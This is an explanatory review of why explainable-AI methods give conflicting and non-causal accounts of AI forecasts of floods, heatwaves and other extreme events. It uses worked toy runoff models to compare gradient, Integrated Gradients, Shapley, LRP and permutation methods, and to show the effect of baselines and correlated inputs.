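# Conflicting explanations of AI predictions of extreme events, and the problem of finding causes

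## Extreme events, AI predictions and after-the-fact explanations

Artificial intelligence (AI) models now forecast storms, floods, heatwaves, droughts and wildfires. Most of them learn statistical patterns from past data, and even their developers usually cannot tell by inspecting a trained model why it predicted a flood on one day but not the next. Researchers therefore use additional methods, known as explainable AI, to work out which inputs drove a prediction. These methods often give conflicting answers. In *Artificial intelligence for modeling and understanding extreme weather and climate events*, a review in Nature Communications, Camps-Valls, Fernández-Torres and colleagues (2025) warn that the explanations can differ greatly between methods, and that all the methods reveal only the correlations a model has learned. So someone who wants to know why a flood happened may get conflicting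 explanations of the model's prediction, and even an explanation on which all the methods agree may not identify a cause of the flood.

### What counts as extreme

The usual definition of an extreme weather event is "an event that is rare at a particular place and time of year". It comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, and appears in *AR6 WGI Chapter 11*, the chapter on extremes in its 2021 assessment.

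Before training a model on rare events, researchers have to define "rare" numerically, for example with a threshold. The threshold can be absolute, meaning the same everywhere, such as 35°C for a hot day. It can also be relative to the local record, such as the 90th percentile, which one day in ten exceeds. The two can give very different results. A cool coastal town may never reach 35°C but still have days above its own 90th percentile every summer.

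The other common measure is the return period, the average time between events of at least a given severity. A 1-in-6-year drought has a roughly 17% chance of occurring in any one year. The IPCC uses this example to show how a changing climate changes the rarity of events. If average soil moisture falls by one standard deviation (a measure of its normal year-to-year variation in 1850–1900), conditions that were once an about 1-in-6-year drought become the norm.

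Some studies reserve the word "extreme" for events without precedent, while others include events that happen several times a year. The events also differ in scale. A tornado can be less than 100 metres across and last a few minutes, while a drought can cover a large region for years. Camps-Valls and colleagues add that definitions based on the most extreme 1% or 5% of values often fall short because they can miss how several variables combine and how impacts build up over time. For example, a dry month can have a greater impact after two dry years than after a wet winter.

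The choice of threshold for an extreme event determines what the model learns to predict, and therefore what any explanation of the model describes. The rarity of these events also affects explanations, because it leaves the model few examples to learn from.

### How AI models predict extremes

Some models are classifiers, which sort cases into categories. A model for tornado reports, for example, takes measurements of a storm and the surrounding air, such as humidity and wind shear (the change of wind with height), and returns the probability that someone will report a tornado in a given area within the next hour or so. The model predicts reports rather than tornadoes themselves, and a tornado that crosses empty land at night may go unreported. Categories make explanations easier to read. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* that a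 classifier has a boundary between its classes, and a researcher can study what moved a case towards one side or the other.

A model of river flow has no such boundary. It is a regression model, which predicts a quantity on a continuous scale, in this case flow in cubic metres per second, from recent rainfall, temperature and soil moisture. Someone then compares the predicted flow with a danger level to decide whether it counts as a flood. An explanation of the prediction has to show whether each input affects the predicted flow, in which direction and by how much. Higgs and colleagues note that most of the influential explanation methods were developed around classification, and that there is little guidance on how to interpret them for regression, even though most core forecasting tasks are regression tasks.

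The most ambitious set-up is a global weather model, which receives the state of the whole atmosphere (temperature, wind, humidity and pressure at every cell of a grid) and predicts the state some hours later. Many of these models feed each prediction back in as the next input, out to ten or fifteen days, so an early error can spread to all the later predictions. A cyclone appears in the output as a region of low pressure and violent wind, even though the model was not told to look for one. Most explanation methods explain a single number, but the forecast contains millions, so the researcher must first choose a number to explain, such as the average wind speed in a box around the storm. A different choice can give a different explanation.

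According to ETV Bharat's *How Google DeepMind's Open-Source WeatherNext AI Gives Forecasters An Extra Day* (2026), WeatherNext learned from nearly 20 terabytes of global atmospheric data and a record of close to 5,000 past storms. It produces a 15-day forecast in under a minute on a single chip. Its grid cells are 28 kilometres wide, around 100 times coarser than those of traditional high-resolution models. Scientists only partly understand why it still achieved state-of-the-art accuracy on cyclones.

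Forecasting centres already use such models in their daily work. The World Meteorological Organization's overview *Artificial intelligence* lists systems at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts and at the national services of Germany, Canada and the United States. According to Jacobs in *NOAA's new AI weather system promises faster forecasts with less computing power*, the US agency NOAA runs three AI-based global systems alongside its physics-based ones, and one of them needs 0.3% of the computing resources of its conventional counterpart for a 16-day forecast. The US National Hurricane Center started using AI models in June 2025 and in 2026 added DeepMind's to some of the blended forecasts that its specialists consult. The Straits Times reports in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that three-day forecasts are now about as good as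 earlier models' two-day ones. China unveiled two AI models specifically for extreme weather in October 2026, according to China Daily's *AI models for extreme weather forecasts built* (2026).

Adoption is patchier outside medium-range weather forecasting. The WMO describes many applications for forecasting the next few hours, or the coming weeks and seasons, as still being tested. It has run a pilot study on river floods with Google and the national services of the Czech Republic, Nigeria, Uruguay and Viet Nam.

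The WMO cautions that AI models may perform less well on rare events. Taimar Ala, director of Estonia's Environmental Agency, goes further in ERR News' *Weatherman*, saying that AI often misjudges rare events and usually underestimates the risk. That looks too sweeping for cyclones, given the hurricane results, but any model that learns from past patterns has less to learn from when there are few past cases. Even hurricane forecasters do not simply follow the models. Dan Brown of the National Hurricane Center told AFP, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that individual models can "wildly flip" their projections from one run to the next, and that specialists have to judge which models best capture a given storm.

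### Explanations after the fact

Some models need no separate explanation, because anyone can inspect the weights of a linear regression or follow the branches of a small decision tree. But researchers rarely use such models to predict extreme events, because they may perform poorly on complex problems.

Other models can be given post hoc explanations, which are accounts of a trained model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training, without changing the model. Some methods change the inputs and record what happens to the output, some trace the calculation backwards through the network, and others fit a simpler model that imitates the original. *Applications of Explainable artificial intelligence in Earth system science* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes explanations in the form of rankings of inputs, heat maps that highlight regions of an image, lists of the past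 time periods that mattered most, and curves that show how the prediction responds as one input rises. Most post hoc methods only approximate the model, and Camps-Valls and colleagues observe that there is no clear definition of a "sufficient" explanation to test them against.

Two quantities that these methods compute, sensitivity and attribution scores, are easy to confuse. Sensitivity is how much the output changes when an input changes slightly, and a saliency map shows this for every input. An attribution score is the share of a prediction that a method assigns to one input, relative to a reference input called the baseline.

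Sensitivity and attribution can give very different results for the same forecast. Suppose a model predicts a flow of 900 cubic metres per second on a river that normally carries 200, after heavy rain on waterlogged ground. The forecast's sensitivity to soil moisture is close to zero, because the soil is so wet that making it slightly wetter or drier barely alters the predicted flow. But the same rain on ordinary soil would have produced a much smaller flood, so an attribution method that uses a day with ordinary soil as its baseline might assign 300 of the extra 700 cubic metres per second to soil moisture. Both results are correct, since sensitivity measures the effect of a small change in soil moisture and attribution measures its contribution relative to the baseline. A forecaster who saw both labelled "importance" would conclude that they contradict each other, and some of the conflict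 between methods is of this harmless kind.

Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation concerns one prediction, such as the forecast for one river on one day. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over a whole set of cases. Permutation importance is a popular global method in which the researcher shuffles the values of one input across cases and measures how much the model's errors grow. In an example from Higgs and colleagues, a farmer deciding when to plant may need a local explanation, while a government body that sets water policy may need a global one.

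The difference between a global ranking of inputs and an explanation of a single prediction matters more for extreme events than for ordinary ones. A global ranking is an average dominated by ordinary days. Snowmelt could rank near the bottom over ten years of river forecasts and still account for most of the one extreme spring flood in that period.

### Three questions that people run together

Suppose a network forecasts a flood in a town, and an explanation method gives the highest score to the water level at an upstream gauge. One might want to know at least three things.

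One question is whether the network's output depended on the gauge reading as much as the score implies. This is a question about faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches what the model computes, whether or not the model is right about the world. Plausibility is a poor test of faithfulness. Higgs and colleagues warn that an explanation can fit a scientist's prior understanding and still fail to reflect how the model reached its prediction.

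An explanation can describe a model faithfully even if the model has learned something false, or something that held in the training data but will fail in the next flood. Good forecasts are some evidence that the model has learned the right relationships, but this evidence is limited because models with different internal relationships can produce similar forecasts. Higgs and colleagues review a study of daily river flow by Tao and colleagues, in which a modified network placed more weight on rainfall than the standard version did. The physics of the river was the same in both cases, so an importance score describes a particular network and is only indirect evidence about the river.

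*What caused the event?* Rain on waterlogged ground raised the river, and the gauge recorded the rise. The network may well have relied on the gauge, and high water upstream does come before high water in the town, but tampering with the gauge could not have prevented the flood. Finding a cause requires knowing what would have happened if some factor had been different, and explanation methods provide no information about that beyond the correlations in the model.

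The word "attribution" makes the last confusion worse, because climate scientists use it for something else. Event attribution estimates how a factor such as greenhouse warming changed an event's probability or intensity, typically by comparing climate simulations of the world as it is with simulations of a world without human emissions. It might find, for instance, that emissions made a heatwave several times more likely. That is a finding about the event, whereas an attribution score describes a model's output, and Camps-Valls and colleagues warn readers not to confuse the two. In many cases the score could not address the climate question anyway, because AI weather models often do not take the concentration of carbon dioxide as an input, and no method can assign a score to a quantity that the model never receives.

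### Why people want explanations

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Weather and Climate Prediction*, identify three problems with models whose workings are hidden. Meteorologists may be reluctant to base a high-stakes decision on an output that comes without reasons. Developers cannot easily diagnose errors. Researchers also learn little about the atmosphere from such models, which is a loss when a model like WeatherNext beats expectations for reasons they only partly understand.

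National weather services emphasise trust most. Kirstine Dale, chief AI officer at the Met Office, the UK's national weather service, says in its *‘AI enables collaboration at a deeper level’* that AI-based forecasts must be "verified, transparent and demonstrably fit for purpose" before operational use. Higgs and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act also encourages the use of explanation methods, because it imposes transparency obligations on high-risk AI systems. Those obligations would apply to a flood or storm model only if it were classed as high-risk.

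These purposes require answering different questions. A developer looking for a bug mostly needs to know what the model used, and can tolerate a wrong lead because retraining the model without the suspect input will show that the lead was wrong. A scientist who wants to learn about heatwaves also needs the model to be right about the world, and a planner deciding whether to restore a wetland or raise a levee needs to know the causes. The forecaster is perhaps in the worst position when two methods conflict. When a warning is due within the hour, there is no time to retrain the model, and the forecaster can't tell from the explanations which one to believe.

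## How different methods divide up the same prediction

A flood model with only two inputs is enough to make explanation methods disagree. Suppose the ground around a river can hold 100 millimetres of water, and everything beyond that runs off into the river. The runoff is then the rain plus the water already in the soil, minus 100, and it cannot fall below zero:

$$f = \max(0,\ \text{rain} + \text{soil} - 100)$$

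On the day of the flood, 80 mm of rain falls on soil that already holds 60 mm of water, so the model predicts 40 mm of runoff. Although the model's workings are fully known, the standard methods' estimates of rain's contribution range from zero to twice the predicted runoff.

Neural networks also use this function. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a simple function. The most common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which turns negative totals into zero. The flood model is a single ReLU unit with two weights of 1 and a bias of −100.

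### Saliency and Input×Gradient

Saliency is the gradient of the output with respect to each input:

$$S_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

Saliency measures how much the prediction would change if an input were slightly higher. The ground is already full on the day of the flood, so one more millimetre of rain, or of water in the soil, would add one millimetre of runoff. Saliency is therefore 1 for both inputs. These values are rates, and they would be the same for a runoff of 4 mm or 400 mm.

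Ranking inputs by how fast the prediction changes with each one can give the opposite order from ranking them by how much they contributed, even in a linear model. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an investor whose final capital is 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. The investor should put the next dollar into the second investment. But if the investor put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first produced $105,000 of the final $115,000.

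Input×Gradient turns the rate into something closer to a contribution by multiplying it by the input's value:

$$A_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

Multiplying each input by its gradient estimates how much the input would contribute if its current effect held all the way down to zero. Rain gets 80 × 1 = 80 and soil gets 60 × 1 = 60. The scores add up to 140, which is 100 more than the runoff, because the method doesn't subtract the 100 mm that the ground absorbed. The gradient is 1 on the day of the flood, but it is 0 over most of the range between that day and one with no rain and empty soil.

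That implied comparison with zero is easy to overlook, and it depends on how the data were prepared. If a researcher records both inputs as departures from an ordinary day with 20 mm of rain and 50 mm in the soil, the same model on the same day gives scores of 60 and 10 instead of 80 and 60. Higgs and colleagues note that for standardised inputs the implied reference is the average state, which is often more sensible than a literal zero. Changing units can also change the scores. Recording a 40°C heatwave as 313 kelvin makes the temperature score almost eight times larger without changing any forecast.

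Inputs of zero are a particular problem when explaining drought predictions. *Carefully choose the baseline* (Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff, 2022) points out that Input×Gradient automatically gives an input of zero a score of zero, even when the zero matters to the prediction. A drought model could rely heavily on a month without rain, and Input×Gradient would still score that month's rainfall as contributing nothing.

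### Integrated Gradients

Gradients also fail when a function levels off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its only input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so saliency and Input×Gradient both assign zero to the input, although nothing else could have produced the output. A tornado model whose predicted probability has levelled off near 100% would have the same problem.

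Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, uses the gradients along the whole way from a baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

$$IG_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Integrated gradients moves all the inputs together in a straight line from their baseline values to their actual values. For each input, it averages the gradient along that line and multiplies it by the distance the input has moved. The result measures how much of the difference between this prediction and the baseline prediction built up through that input as all the inputs changed together.

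With a baseline of no rain and no water in the soil, the total amount of water rises from 0 to 140 mm on the straight line from the baseline to the actual values. It passes 100 mm five-sevenths of the way along. The gradient is 0 before that point and 1 after it, so the average is two-sevenths. Rain gets 80 × 2/7 = 22.9 and soil gets 60 × 2/7 = 17.1.

These scores add up to exactly 40, the output at the actual input minus the output at the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the scores always add up to this difference, a property they call completeness. Completeness guarantees that the method divides up the right total, but many other divisions of 40 would also satisfy it.

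### Shapley values

One method is to remove each input in turn. Without the rain there is no runoff, so rain seems to account for all 40 mm. Without the water in the soil there is no runoff either, so soil water also seems to account for all 40 mm. The total is 80 mm because the flood required both inputs, and removing them one at a time counts the same runoff twice.

Shapley values, which come from the theory of how players in a cooperative game should share its proceeds, avoid the double counting. Start at the baseline, switch the inputs to their actual values one at a time, and record how much each switch changes the output. The result depends on the order of switching, so the method averages over all orders:

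$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all inputs, $S$ is a group of inputs that does not include input $i$, and $v(S)$ is the output when the inputs in $S$ have their actual values and the rest have their baseline values. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $i$. The formula gives the average change in the prediction when $i$ is added to the inputs before it.

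Two inputs can be switched in only two orders. From the zero baseline, switching rain first adds nothing, because the empty ground can hold all 80 mm, and switching soil afterwards adds 40. In the other order, soil adds nothing and rain adds 40. Each input therefore adds 20 on average.

For the same model, day and baseline, Integrated Gradients gives 22.9 and 17.1, while Shapley gives 20 and 20. The results differ because the methods take different routes from the baseline to the actual input. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) describes the possible inputs as a box with the baseline at one corner and the actual input at the opposite corner. Integrated Gradients follows the diagonal, whereas Shapley averages over all the routes along the edges. If the rain and the soil water were split into many small portions and added in random order, the Shapley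 result would approach 22.9 and 17.1.

Integrated Gradients and Shapley can disagree even when the function has no threshold. For the cube of the sum of two inputs with values 5 and 1, Sundararajan and Najmi calculate scores of 180 and 36 with Integrated Gradients and 170 and 46 with Shapley. The gap can be much larger when the output equals the smaller of two inputs, as plant growth might if it is limited by whichever of water or light is scarcer. With inputs of 1 and 3 and a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients attributes the whole output to the smaller input, while Shapley attributes half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues, who developed Integrated Gradients, call the preference for one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

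Exact Shapley values also take a lot of computation, because twenty inputs already have more than a million subsets and a weather map has thousands of cells. The SHAP family of methods therefore relies on approximations. Deep SHAP, for example, computes Shapley values for small parts of a network and passes the results backwards through it. Versions of SHAP also differ in how they fill in missing inputs. Some use baseline values, which can create weather that never occurs, while conditional versions use values that fit the known inputs.

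### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the prediction and works backwards. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) treat the output as a quantity of "relevance". Each unit passes its relevance back to the units that feed it, divided according to what each one contributed, until all of it reaches the inputs. There are several rules for dividing the relevance, and the resulting explanation depends on which one is used.

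Under the epsilon rule, each unit shares relevance in proportion to the weighted value that arrived from each source:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is the value of unit $i$ times its weight in unit $j$, and $z_j$ is the sum of these products plus the bias. The small number $\varepsilon$ prevents division by a number close to zero. In the flood model, rain contributes 80, soil contributes 60 and the bias subtracts 100, so $z_j$ is 40, and the relevance is also 40. Ignoring $\varepsilon$, rain gets 80/40 × 40 = 80 and soil gets 60/40 × 40 = 60.

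Those are also the Input×Gradient scores. Ancona and colleagues prove that the epsilon rule and Input×Gradient are equivalent in any network that uses only ReLUs. The epsilon rule in effect multiplies by the ratio of each unit's output to its total input, while the gradient multiplies by the unit's slope. For a ReLU, both are 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) also reports the equivalence, for all piecewise linear functions. Because the two methods do the same calculation on a ReLU network, their agreement gives a forecaster no additional evidence that the explanation is right.

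Bach and colleagues allow the relevance that the bias absorbs to be redistributed to the inputs. Assigning each input half of the missing −100 changes the scores to 30 and 10. They now add up to 40, but splitting the −100 equally is only a convention.

The alpha1-beta0 rule ignores everything that pushed a unit's total down:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}^{+}}{z_j^{+}}\,R_j$$

The plus sign means that only positive values count, and $z_j^+$ is their sum, including the bias if it is positive. The method therefore divides the prediction among only the inputs that raised it. This excludes the bias of −100, so rain gets 80/140 × 40 = 22.9 and soil gets 60/140 × 40 = 17.1. These scores equal those of Integrated Gradients from the zero baseline, but only because this model is a single unit and both methods happen to split the runoff in the ratio 80 to 60.

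If the model also subtracted the water that an upstream reservoir holds back, the rule would ignore this negative contribution and give the reservoir a score of zero, however much flooding it had prevented. Higgs and colleagues warn that such rules can distort the balance of opposing effects in weather and climate, but consider them useful for identifying the inputs that actively drive a heatwave or heavy rainfall.

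### Permutation importance

Permutation importance applies to a whole record of cases, not to a single day. It is the average error after shuffling one input minus the average error before:

$$P_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} L\bigl(f(X^{(i,k)}),\,y\bigr) - L\bigl(f(X),\,y\bigr)$$

$L$ is the average error, $y$ is the set of observed outcomes, and $X^{(i,k)}$ is the record after the $k$-th shuffle of input $i$. The method estimates how much worse the forecasts would be, over the whole record, without the information in input $i$.

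Suppose the record has three days: the flood, an ordinary day with 20 mm of rain and 50 mm in the soil, and a storm that drops 80 mm on dry soil holding 20 mm. Suppose the model correctly forecasts 40, 0 and 0. If the flood day and the ordinary day swap their rain, their forecasts become 0 and 30. The errors are 40 and 30, which average 23.3 over the three days. Averaging the error over every possible shuffle gives an importance of 11.1 for rain and 13.3 for soil.

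### Changing the baseline

A zero baseline represents a place with no rain and no water in the soil, which few people would choose as a comparison. A more useful baseline may be an ordinary day or the storm on dry soil, which brought equally heavy rain without a flood. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can use any of these baselines.

Starting from the ordinary day, the total rises from 70 to 140 mm. It passes 100 mm three-sevenths of the way, and the gradient is 1 for the remaining four-sevenths. Rain rises by 60 mm, so it is credited with 60 × 4/7 = 34.3 mm of runoff, and soil, which rises by 10 mm, is credited with 5.7 mm. The Shapley method averages each input's contribution over the two orders in which the inputs can be switched. If rain is switched first, it raises the runoff from 0 to 30 mm and soil then adds 10 mm. If soil is switched first, it adds nothing and rain then adds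 40 mm. The averages are 35 mm for rain and 5 mm for soil.

From the storm on dry soil, rain is the same in the baseline and in the flood, so it gets nothing under either method.

| Baseline (rain, soil) | Part of the line with runoff | Integrated Gradients (rain, soil) | Rain switched first (rain, soil) | Soil switched first (rain, soil) | Shapley (rain, soil) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (0, 0) | 2/7 | 22.9, 17.1 | 0, 40 | 40, 0 | 20, 20 |
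| Ordinary day (20, 50) | 4/7 | 34.3, 5.7 | 30, 10 | 40, 0 | 35, 5 |
| Storm on dry soil (80, 20) | All | 0, 40 | 0, 40 | 0, 40 | 0, 40 |

Changing the baseline from the ordinary day to the storm on dry soil takes rain from seven times as important as soil to irrelevant. SHAP users often supply a sample of past days instead of a single baseline, and the method averages the scores across those days. A sample containing the ordinary day and the storm on dry soil gives 17.5 to rain and 22.5 to soil. These scores match neither comparison and would change with the mix of days in the sample.

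Larger models behave similarly. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, describes earlier work in which most Integrated Gradients scores for the same model and input could change sign when the baseline was changed from zero to an average.

### Why thresholds make this worse

A different baseline would change the scores even in a model without a threshold. If the output were rain plus soil, the scores for rain and soil would be 60 and 10 from the ordinary day, and 0 and 40 from the storm on dry soil. But the totals would then be 70 and 40, which would hint that the baseline had changed. With the threshold, the runoff is zero at all three baselines, so the scores always add up to 40 mm and the total doesn't show which baseline someone used. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the output at the baseline is close to zero, but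 all three baselines pass that check.

Thresholds also make the effect of one input depend on the others. A rise in rain from 20 to 80 mm adds 40 mm of runoff if the soil already holds 60 mm of water, 30 if it holds 50, and none if it holds 20. In a linear model the same rise would always add 60. Ancona and colleagues prove that on linear models the gradient-based attribution methods all give the same result when they use a zero baseline. They explain the differences on other models by the fact that one number per input cannot fully describe how inputs interact. Extreme events often need several conditions at once, such as heavy rain and wet ground, and taking either of these as given makes the other look decisive.

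The methods may agree on ordinary days. For a day with 30 mm of rain and 50 mm in the soil, compared with the ordinary day, saliency and all the attribution methods above give zero to both inputs. Someone who tested the methods mainly on such days would conclude that they agree well, and would miss their disagreement about floods.

Scores can also jump at the threshold. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) shows this with a single ReLU of the same form as the flood model. In the flood model, with 80 mm of rain and 19.9 mm of water in the soil, Input×Gradient gives both inputs a score of 0. Another 0.2 mm in the soil raises the scores to 80 for rain and 20.1 for soil water, although the predicted runoff is only 0.1 mm. Integrated Gradients from the zero baseline avoids this jump, giving scores of about 0.08 and 0.02.

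These calculations on a toy model prove that reversals can happen in a model that forecasts perfectly. Finding out how often they happen in a real flood model, with thousands of units and dozens of inputs, requires measurement.

### One temperature map, four baselines

Mamalakis and colleagues tested the effect of the baseline on a network with 10,512 inputs. They used 80 simulations of the years 1850 to 2100 from one climate model. The simulations share outside influences, such as greenhouse gases and volcanic eruptions, but differ in their natural fluctuations. The network received a map of one year's temperatures from a single simulation and had to predict that year's global average temperature across all 80. To do so, it had to detect the underlying warming despite fluctuations such as El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. The researchers trained it on 70 simulations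 and tested it on the other 10, where its average error was only 0.068°C.

They then explained a single prediction, 15.4°C for the year 2022 in one simulation, with Integrated Gradients and Deep SHAP and four baselines.

| Baseline | Network's output for it | Difference to divide up | Where the scores were largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | About 0°C | +15.4°C | Most of the zone between 55°S and 55°N, parts of Antarctica |
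| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | +1.3°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North and South America, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |
| The year 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C | Northern Pacific and Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18°C | −2.6°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |

The Himalayas stand out when the baseline is the late nineteenth century but not when it is zero, while much of the deep tropics stands out only when it is zero. The two methods gave almost identical maps whenever they shared a baseline, so the baseline mattered far more than the method in this experiment. The researchers attribute the agreement to the simple network and a nearly linear task, which fits the result of Ancona and colleagues.

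This is good evidence that the baseline can change an explanation completely, but it comes from one network and one map of annual average temperatures, which are very different from extreme events. The methods would probably also differ more on a model with sharp thresholds.

A reader could easily mistake the maps for a finding about the climate. The researchers phrase the comparison with 1850–1880 as the question of which regions made 2022 warmer, yet the high latitudes, which had warmed a great deal, got scores close to zero. Mamalakis and colleagues suggest that temperatures there fluctuate too much for the network to rely on them. If so, the map correctly shows which regions the network used but is a poor guide to which regions had warmed.

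### When the questions differ, and when they do not

Mamalakis and colleagues regard baseline dependence as an advantage. Asking why the network predicted 15.4°C rather than 14.1°C is different from asking why it predicted 15.4°C rather than 18°C, so there is no reason to expect the same map for both. Sarpong and Commey also consider baseline dependence the correct behaviour. They think it becomes a failure only if researchers leave the baseline unstated or present the result as the only possible one. Higgs and colleagues extend the argument from baselines to whole methods, which they sort into three families by the question each is used to answer.

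This reply resolves much of the conflict in the flood example. A planner who asks why the river flooded this time, when an equally heavy storm last month did no harm, should use that storm as the baseline and conclude that the wet soil made the difference. A resident who asks why today was worse than an ordinary day should mostly blame the rain. Both are right, and the saliency scores of 1 and 1 contradict neither answer.

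But the reply works only if readers know which question an explanation answers, and Mamalakis and colleagues found that geoscience studies typically did not discuss the baseline. They also argue that classifiers need only one baseline, chosen to carry no information, because the boundary between the classes already defines the comparison. That would simplify explanations of extremes, since a warning level turns a forecast into a choice between flood and no flood. The flood example gives some reason to doubt that one baseline is enough. The storm on dry soil and a day with 40 mm of rain on soil holding 60 mm both total 100 mm of water, so both lie exactly on the boundary. Using the first as the baseline attributes everything to soil, while using the second attributes everything to rain.

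Different methods can still give different answers to the same question. From an identical baseline, Integrated Gradients gave 22.9 and 17.1, while Shapley values gave 20 and 20. Integrated Gradients changes the inputs together and Shapley values change them one at a time, so the questions differ mathematically, but forecasters have no reason to care about that difference. In ordinary language, "How much of the runoff is due to rain, compared with no rain and empty soil?" is a single question, and its answer depends on the method chosen.

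Scores that depend on how a network happens to be wired are even harder to defend. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that two networks with the same output for every possible input should get the same explanation, and they show that LRP can violate this. The alpha1-beta0 rule does so in the flood model. If a network uses two extra units to compute the rain as twice the rain minus the rain, its forecasts do not change, but the rule now counts 160 for rain, ignores the −80 and counts 60 for soil. Rain's score rises from 22.9 to 29.1, and soil's falls from 17.1 to 10.9. Training could produce either version by chance. Deep SHAP has a similar weakness. Sundararajan and Najmi show that for the product of three inputs that are all 1, with a zero baseline, it gives a half to whichever input the network multiplies in last and a quarter to each of the others. Exact Shapley values would give a third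 to each.

Other disagreements come from calculation errors. Computers approximate the integral in Integrated Gradients with a limited number of steps. With ten steps from the zero baseline, the flood scores are 24 and 18, which add up to 42 instead of 40. With a single step, they are 80 and 60, the same as Input×Gradient. Methods that rely on random samples can also give different scores from run to run. In the three-day record, one shuffle can give rain an importance from 0 to 23.3 and soil an importance from 0 to 26.7, so a single run could rank either input first.

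Sarpong and Commey propose a sequence of checks for telling these cases apart. Researchers should first confirm that both methods explain the same output and divide the inputs the same way. They should then compare the baselines and how each method handles missing inputs, and rerun each method with more steps or samples to measure its calculation error. They should report that the methods disagree only if the scores still differ after these checks.

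## Correlated inputs and the proven limits of attribution

Weather inputs are strongly correlated because they describe the same air, land and water. A grid cell in the middle of a heatwave is surrounded by other hot cells, and hot days tend to be dry. Some correlations span oceans, as when El Niño shifts rainfall on other continents. A modeller with a dozen inputs can drop the near-duplicates, but dropping near-duplicate cells from a weather map would destroy the spatial patterns the network relies on.

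Correlation is a particular problem for Shapley values, which measure an input's contribution by comparing predictions with and without it. A model cannot run with an input missing, so the method substitutes values from other days. When inputs are correlated, the result depends on which days the values come from.

### Two ways to fill in a missing input

The marginal version of Shapley values uses days drawn at random from the whole record, whatever the known inputs are today. The value of a group of known inputs $S$ is then

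$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

where $x_S$ stands for today's values of the known inputs, $X_{\bar S}$ for the values that fill in the others, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average. The conditional version uses only days on which the known inputs had the same values as today:

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

Either can serve as $v(S)$ in the Shapley formula, and they give the same scores when the inputs are independent. Some researchers call them interventional and observational, or off-manifold and on-manifold.

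Suppose a heatwave model takes air temperature and snow depth as inputs. To measure the contribution of a 38°C reading, the marginal version pairs it with snow depths from random days, some of them in January, so the model has to make a prediction for 38°C over half a metre of snow. This is an off-manifold input, a combination of values that does not occur in the real system. The model was not trained on anything like it, so the output that goes into the scores could be almost anything. *Threading the Needle*, a 2022 paper on on- and off-manifold value functions, gives the example of an image classifier that tends to assign the label "dog" to any picture with many random black pixels. If the method blacks out missing pixels, the explanation for a picture of a real dog may partly reflect this quirk.

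The conditional version avoids impossible weather but is much harder to compute. It requires the distribution of snow depth on days with exactly this temperature, and similar distributions for every other group of inputs. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that these distributions are typically unknown, and approximates them with large models pretrained on tables of data. Record-breaking events are probably the hardest case, since the historical data contain few or no similar days.

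### Two sensors with the same reading

An example with two identical sensors shows how the versions differ. Both sensors record temperature as a departure from average, so each has a mean of 0, and they always give the same reading. Today both read 2. The model uses only the first sensor, $f = x_1$, so it predicts 2, and there are 2 units to divide between the sensors.

| Known inputs | Marginal value | Conditional value |
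|---|---|---|
| Neither sensor | 0 | 0 |
| First sensor only | 2 | 2 |
| Second sensor only | 0 | 2 |
| Both sensors | 2 | 2 |

The columns differ only when the second sensor alone is known. The marginal version then draws the first sensor's reading from the whole record, where it averages 0. The conditional version uses a reading of 2 for the first sensor, because it must match the second.

In the marginal column, adding the first sensor always raises the value by 2 and adding the second never changes it, so the scores are 2 and 0. In the conditional column, whichever sensor is added first raises the value by 2 and the other adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each sensor a score of 1.

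Both results have drawbacks. The marginal calculation includes days on which the first sensor reads −3 and the second reads 2, a combination that never occurs. The conditional calculation gives half the credit to a sensor that an engineer could disconnect without changing any forecast.

### Equally accurate models

Suppose another model uses only the second sensor, $f = x_2$. It makes the same forecast as the first model on every day in the record, yet its marginal scores are 0 and 2. A third model, $f = 3x_1 - 2x_2$, also makes the same forecasts, but its marginal scores are 6 and −4. The conditional scores are 1 and 1 for all three models.

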